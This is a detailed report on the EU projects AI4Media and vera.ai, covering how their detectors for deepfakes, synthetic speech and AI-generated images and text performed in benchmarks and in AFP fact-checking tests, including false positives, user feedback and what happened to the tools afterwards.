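For synthetic speech, CERTH adapted a network designed for images. The detector converts a recording into a picture of its frequencies over time and looks for patterns across the whole picture. It had an equal error rate (EER) of 7.75% on ASVspoof 2019, a standard test of synthetic speech, compared with 13.60% for the basic network. Two specialised systems, AASIST and RawNet2, had error rates of about 1.1%. The project report claims that CERTH's detector outperformed a third system, but that system's error rate was slightly lower, at 7.69%. CERTH intended the new detector for the existing speech service, but on these figures alone it would have been a poor choice.

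CERTH and Fraunhofer IDMT also released a dataset that other developers can train on. It contains about 17 hours of English, German and Spanish speech from 156 voices, half of it synthetic.

Other work made detectors small enough for phones, so that a journalist could check confidential material without uploading it. The most successful technique, knowledge distillation, trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. A distilled model with a tenth of the original's parameters (the numbers a network learns) was 97.7% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the original. Deleting 90% of the original's parameters instead reduced its accuracy to 55.3%. CERTH had already built an Android demonstration app around an earlier compressed image detector. The accuracy figures are for familiar types of fake, and compression does not in itself improve detection of unfamiliar ones.

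### Fakes collected from social media

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) provided a tougher test, using material that people had encountered online. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. The items came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection platform that journalists and fact-checkers used.

The AUC of open-source detectors fell by an average of 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with the datasets in their original publications. The stated figure for video is 50%, although the published table of scores implies about 41%. AASIST and RawNet2, the two speech systems that had beaten CERTH's, scored 0.43 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. UFD fell from 0.94 to 0.56 and classified practically every image as fake. RINE was not tested. It uses CLIP, as UFD does, so it might have had similar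 problems, but its use of the earlier layers might have helped.

The best commercial systems reached 78% accuracy for video, 82% for images and 89% for audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some recordings. But the collection is likely to be harder than a random sample of posts, because users often submitted items that they could not judge by eye. Some of the failures would matter in a newsroom. Background music lowered audio detectors' accuracy by 18%, and video detectors struggled when only some of the faces in a clip were fake, the problem MINTIME addresses.

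A newer benchmark, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), found that existing detectors did not transfer reliably to generated videos of crises, and that simulated sharing on social media made them perform even worse.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited pictures, many of which had circulated with false claims about events, and 638 real photographs. Ten specialised image detectors averaged 58.0% balanced accuracy on it and caught only 27.6% of the fakes. RINE was again absent. The same ten averaged about 77% on a collection of social media images that CERTH had helped to build. The fakes in that collection came from accounts that openly share AI images, whereas many of those in *WildAIGC-Bench* are realistic news scenes or small edits to real photographs. In one case, someone had removed two parked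 vehicles from a photo to suggest that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems tested both accepted the original and flagged the edited version.

General-purpose AI models did better than the specialised detectors, averaging 73.1%, with Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash scoring highest at 79.2%. They could use captions, watermarks and knowledge of the event as well as the pixels. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts to just the picture, the share of fakes detected fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points for the general-purpose models but rose by 5 points for the specialised detectors. Some of the general-purpose models may also have been trained on the images.

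## How vera.ai and later projects used and tested the tools

vera.ai, short for "VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence", was a project devoted entirely to verification. It started in September 2022, two years before AI4Media ended. Four of its 14 partners, CERTH, Deutsche Welle, ATC and Fraunhofer IDMT, were also partners in AI4Media, and CERTH coordinated the new project. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and EU DisinfoLab, which were only associate members of AI4Media, were full partners in vera.ai. The French news agency AFP, which has a large fact-checking operation, was also a full partner. The University of Naples contributed image forensics, and the Slovak research institute KInIT worked on text. The project ended on 31 October 2025, according to the EBU's *And that's a wrap! Conclusion of the veraAI project*.

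vera.ai was not simply a continuation of AI4Media. DW's *Completing vera.ai* places it at the end of a different series of EU projects, after InVID and WeVerify. InVID launched the verification plugin, a free browser extension, in 2017. WeVerify added tools for analysing social networks and a database of claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. AFP leads the plugin's development, and most of vera.ai's testing took place there.

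### What carried over from AI4Media

Tsabouraki lists five vera.ai services that ATC had built into a demonstration version of Truly Media by June 2025. They overlap with AI4Media's eight services, but the project documents don't identify any of the five as an unchanged AI4Media model.

| Material | AI4Media | vera.ai | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in video | CERTH's deepfake detector | CERTH's deepfake detector | Successor, with a retrained model |
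| Long videos | CERTH's video summary | CERTH's keyframe selection | Different function, from the InVID line |
| Images | None | Detectors from CERTH and Naples | New service, including RINE |
| Text | CEA's GPT-2 detector | KInIT's detector | New service from another developer |
| Speech | Detectors from Fraunhofer IDMT and CERTH | Fraunhofer IDMT's detector | Probably a successor |

The deepfake detector in vera.ai goes back to WeVerify, so the AI4Media version may have the same origin.

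A sixth tool, which ATC did not add to Truly Media, finds segments that several recordings share and closely resembles AI4Media's audio matching. AFP tried it on a clip of Joe Biden that someone had cut to make him sound incoherent. A fact-checker had needed a couple of hours to match the clip with the original by hand, and the tool did it in seconds. The fact-checker still needed editing software to show what was missing. In another case the tool missed a two-second sentence because the developers had set the minimum segment length at three seconds.

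RINE, the image detector, is the clearest shared result of AI4Media and vera.ai. Koutlis and Papadopoulos acknowledge partial funding from both projects. AI4Europe, an EU platform for AI research, lists an image detector that uses CLIP's intermediate layers among vera.ai's results, which is a description of RINE. Both projects can fairly claim it, but a combined list of their achievements should include it only once.

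### Six rounds of testing

AI4Media's test results are hard to find, whereas vera.ai published its own in detail. *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes six test cycles between October 2023 and July 2025. AFP tested tools through the plugin, often on material that fact-checkers were investigating at the time. Deutsche Welle and the EBU ran separate sessions in which 52 people, mostly from journalism and research, tried prototypes and discussed them with the developers. The evaluators worked for the project's partners, which is a reason for caution, but they report many failures.

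In June 2025, AFP launched a survey of plugin users at an international fact-checking conference. The 72 respondents gave the plugin 3.94 out of 5 for overall satisfaction and 3.83 for trust in its results. Their scores for individual tools varied more.

| Tool | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Keyframes | 4.44 |
| Assistant, which suggests suitable tools | 3.56 |
| CheckGIF, which animates the difference between two images | 3.51 |
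| Detector for AI-generated images | 3.44 |
| Detector for face deepfakes in video | 3.22 |
| Geolocation, which estimates where a photo was taken | 3.02 |

The most popular tool, keyframes, extracts a still from each scene of a video so that the user can search for earlier copies. It does not try to detect fakes. Of the 72 survey respondents, 47 named it as the most useful tool for their daily work. This fits the evaluators' observation that most falsified videos on social media are existing footage in a misleading context, like the clip from Brussels. The survey probably makes the plugin as a whole look better than it is, since people who had stopped using it were unlikely to answer. Some tools also received far fewer ratings than keyframes.

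### Image detectors and false positives

The main image detector that AFP opened to registered users was LDM, from the University of Naples. Fact-checkers soon used it in published work, for example against a disinformation campaign about protesting farmers in India.

RINE took longer. *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) reports that two versions were in the plugin from February 2024, but that at first only AFP's own team could run them. AI4Media's statement that RINE reached journalists through a plugin is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

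AFP had good reason to hold back the version of RINE trained on ProGAN images. During the 2024 US election campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's team had used AI to enlarge the crowd in a photo from Detroit, and this version flagged the photo as synthetic. If AFP had released it, a journalist could have published the result as support for Trump's claim. An American academic project made this mistake with a different detector and took 24 hours to retract the result.

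In a later test on 34 real photos, the ProGAN version wrongly flagged nine, another version of RINE flagged four, and LDM flagged none. CERTH then produced a new version, "in the wild" (ITW) RINE, and retrained it during the fifth cycle. It wrongly flagged one of the same photos, a copy of a widely shared AFP picture of Elon Musk.

For the last cycle, AFP ran the detectors on 336 real and 535 fake images from the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, then tested them on 1,345 real and 1,346 fake images. It counted an image as fake if the detector's score was at least 0.70, the cutoff AFP had adopted early in the evaluation.

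| Detector | AFP: real images flagged | AFP: fakes caught | Viginum: real images flagged | Viginum: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM (Naples) | 3 (0.9%) | 91 (17%) | 2% | 20% |
| ITW RINE (CERTH) | 6 (1.8%) | 287 (54%) | 3% | 53% |
| ITW SPAI (CERTH) | 19 (5.7%) | 280 (52%) | 6% | 55% |
| DINO-multiGen (Naples) | 19 (5.7%) | 347 (65%) | 5% | 65% |
| B-Free (Naples) | 47 (14%) | 358 (67%) | 14% | 66% |
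| B-Free SigLIP (Naples) | 54 (16%) | 313 (59%) | 13% | 59% |

The AFP percentages are calculated from the image counts, because the published rates for RINE and SPAI do not always match those counts. The two tests agree closely but are not independent, because Viginum's images included all of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and both tests ran through AFP's software, which returned errors for some images.

ITW RINE looks like the best compromise if the main concern is wrongly flagging real images. It caught more than twice as many fakes as LDM and flagged only slightly more real images. Viginum also measured an AUC of 0.89 for RINE, which is encouraging because UFD, the earlier CLIP-based detector, had done little better than chance on Deepfake-Eval-2024. But CERTH had retrained RINE by then, so the score does not apply to the published version. The score may also be too high if the new training data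 resembled the test images.

In Viginum's test, where half of the images were fake, 95% of ITW RINE's alerts were correct. If a newsroom checked 1,000 images, 50 of them fake, the same error rates would give about 27 correct alerts and 29 false ones.

LDM's detection rate is low partly because the generator traces it relies on fade as people copy and compress a picture. AFP therefore advises fact-checkers to look for the earliest copy online. Degraded copies can also cause false positives. All three real images that LDM flagged in AFP's test were heavily pixelated, and it did not flag sharper copies of one of them, a photo of a Turkish shooter at the Paris Olympics. Teyssou and colleagues suggest that these cases may not count against the detector, since the images' authenticity and origin are uncertain. That is generous to the detector, at least for the photo of the shooter, because journalists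 often have only a degraded copy.

In response to these problems, the developers began releasing detectors in stages, first to the project team, then to registered testers and then to a wider group. In September 2025, the plugin still offered ITW RINE only to the project team. The developers also changed the plugin to store the result when an image scores 70% or more, and to show it to anyone who later submits a similar copy that scores low. This helps with degraded copies, but a stored false positive can mislead the next user as well, and AFP describes that problem as only partly solved.

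### Background faces and a fake Giorgia Meloni

The deepfake detector had trouble with crowds. It flagged blurred background faces in an Associated Press video of a Kremlin ceremony and in footage of a Trump rally. An experienced fact-checker would probably not believe that someone had swapped an anonymous spectator's face, but such errors make it harder to trust the detector when it flags the person at the centre of the picture.

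In a more serious case from July 2025, videos showed a Palestinian journalist covered in blood after an attack on a café in Gaza, and people online accused her of staging them. The detector classified two of the videos as deepfakes, although nobody suspected a face swap. AFP's evaluators advised the fact-checking editor not to use the results as proof. Without that advice, a false positive could have been used as evidence against the journalist.

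The detector also missed a well-known deepfake of the actor Morgan Freeman, which a speaker showed to fact-checkers in 2023 to illustrate the tool's limits. CERTH had not trained the detector on lip-syncing, the technique that probably produced the clip. After these tests, the interface listed face swaps and face re-enactment as the only manipulations the tool covers, and AFP updated the warning above it. CERTH also supplied a new model, and AFP added a chart of the score over the length of the video.

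Speech detection did worst. AFP gave the second version of Fraunhofer IDMT's detector 17 fake recordings, and it missed 13. It flagged most of the other four only in part, including a fake recording of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, promoting a cryptocurrency scam. A journalist could take a partial result to mean that someone had inserted a few false words into a real speech. The detector also wrongly flagged four of ten real voices. The samples are small, but the errors are too frequent for a newsroom, and Teyssou and colleagues conclude that the tool was not ready for release. Fraunhofer IDMT fixed some problems in the training material and argued that public test datasets do not reflect how attackers work.

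Even so, the EBU included the speech detector in a list of tools available through Truly Media in September 2025. People who asked for access because of that list would also have needed AFP's results.

### What users wanted to see beside a score

Users' most persistent complaint was that they did not trust a percentage or a label such as "AI-generated" on its own. Tsabouraki reports that they wanted a reason, for example that a sentence is probably synthetic because its phrasing is repetitive. Without an explanation, they distrusted even correct results. Fact-checkers had made much the same request in AI4Media's 2022 survey.

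Some scores were confusing. An AFP fact-checker submitted an article from a Russian website to the text detector, which gave it 0%, indicating that a human had written it. The same screen highlighted several sentences as suspicious because a separate calculation, hidden from the user, had given them about 55%.

ATC changed Truly Media's text detector to show a likelihood bar with a category and an explanation of what the result means. For speech, the colour key now appears above the recording, and a note explains how to read each segment's score. Users can also slow the playback to listen to a suspicious passage. Several testers still wanted to know why a particular segment received its score, which the changes do not explain.

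The evaluators disagreed on how to present uncertainty. Participants in the Deutsche Welle and EBU sessions liked scores for short segments and preferred to avoid red and green, since green suggests that a recording is safe to use. AFP wanted one overall score and traffic-light colours because people look for a quick answer. It also advised Fraunhofer IDMT not to display the tool's theoretical false positive rate because it made users reluctant to rely on the tool, whereas the design principles from the other sessions include openness about error rates. AFP had a point about this particular figure, since its own tests had shown many more errors, but that is a reason to publish a measured rate instead.

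Akis Papadopoulos of CERTH, who coordinated vera.ai, described such tools to the European Commission as a "first line of defence" that flags suspicious material quickly and leaves the judgement to people. The argument for this is mostly speed, since there is too much material to examine by hand and a rough warning can show a journalist where to look first. The test results support a more limited role. The tools missed a third to half of the fakes, or four-fifths in LDM's case, so the lack of a warning doesn't show that an item is real. AFP designed the plugin to help debunk fakes, not to confirm that something is real, though France 24 cited a low score as a clue that the Harris photo was authentic. Teyssou and colleagues note that newsroom guidelines generally take what seems a safer approach, treating a detector's result as additional evidence after a journalist has found other inconsistencies.

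### Repeated claims and coordinated accounts

vera.ai also worked on two needs that AI4Media's services had left open. One was to recognise claims that someone has already debunked. The Database of Known Fakes, which began in WeVerify, held about 190,500 claims from fact-checkers by August 2025. The plugin's assistant searches it automatically when a user analyses a web page. The database can also group similar claims in different languages and show how a story developed over time. Its image search was less reliable and did not always find every article about a picture.

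The other need was to find the networks behind a story. The University of Urbino built a system that monitored known problematic accounts on Facebook and sent an alert when groups of them shared the same links. In March 2024, evaluators reviewed 134 of the items it found. Only three contained something a fact-checker could check, and most of the rest were memes, satire or opinion. A respondent in 2022 had complained of similar "AI noise".

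The system was more useful to researchers, who used it to map different kinds of coordinated sharing. Meta closed CrowdTangle, the service that supplied the system's data, in August 2024. The team continued with less automation and still identified a campaign in early 2025 that spread AI-generated pictures of Pope Francis in hospital through more than 300,000 posts in under four days. The parallel project AI4Trust focuses on this kind of monitoring across social media and news sites.

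### After vera.ai

The plugin is still in use after the end of all three projects that funded its development. An early description of vera.ai on AI4Europe mentions 53,000 users. By early 2026, more than 160,000 people used the plugin every week, according to DW, although *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) puts the figure at over 140,000. Neither figure is a good measure of how much the detectors are used, because most of vera.ai's advanced tools require registration and only 1,388 people had signed up as testers by autumn 2025. The keyframe tool alone received more than 47,000 requests in the first half of 2025.

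AFP has promised to keep the plugin free and its interface open source. Since August 2025, the plugin has also read C2PA data, a digital record of origin that some image generators attach to their files. If the record is still attached, the plugin can use it to identify an AI image without having to infer this from the pixels.

It is less clear what Truly Media's paying customers have gained. In September 2025, the vera.ai services were available to members of the European Digital Media Observatory and associated organisations. ATC and Deutsche Welle were still exploring whether to add the more mature ones to the commercial product, according to Teyssou and colleagues' report on the tools. That depended on licences, fees and guarantees that the research partners would keep their services running. CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools* states that the partners have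 continued to support and improve the tools since the project ended, but does not mention adding them to the commercial product. Customers do have the core platform, including its reverse image search. ATC was rebuilding that platform and planned to move the vera.ai services to the new version.

ATC, Deutsche Welle and CERTH are working together again in AI-CODE, which draws on vera.ai's results. EU DisinfoLab's *'AI Against Disinformation' cluster* describes AI-CODE's aim as providing generative AI services that coach media professionals to use such technology credibly and to work on new kinds of social media. This aim is broader than detecting fakes. Deutsche Welle also takes part in news polygraph, another project against disinformation. In early 2026, it expected several more projects to begin later that year but did not name them.
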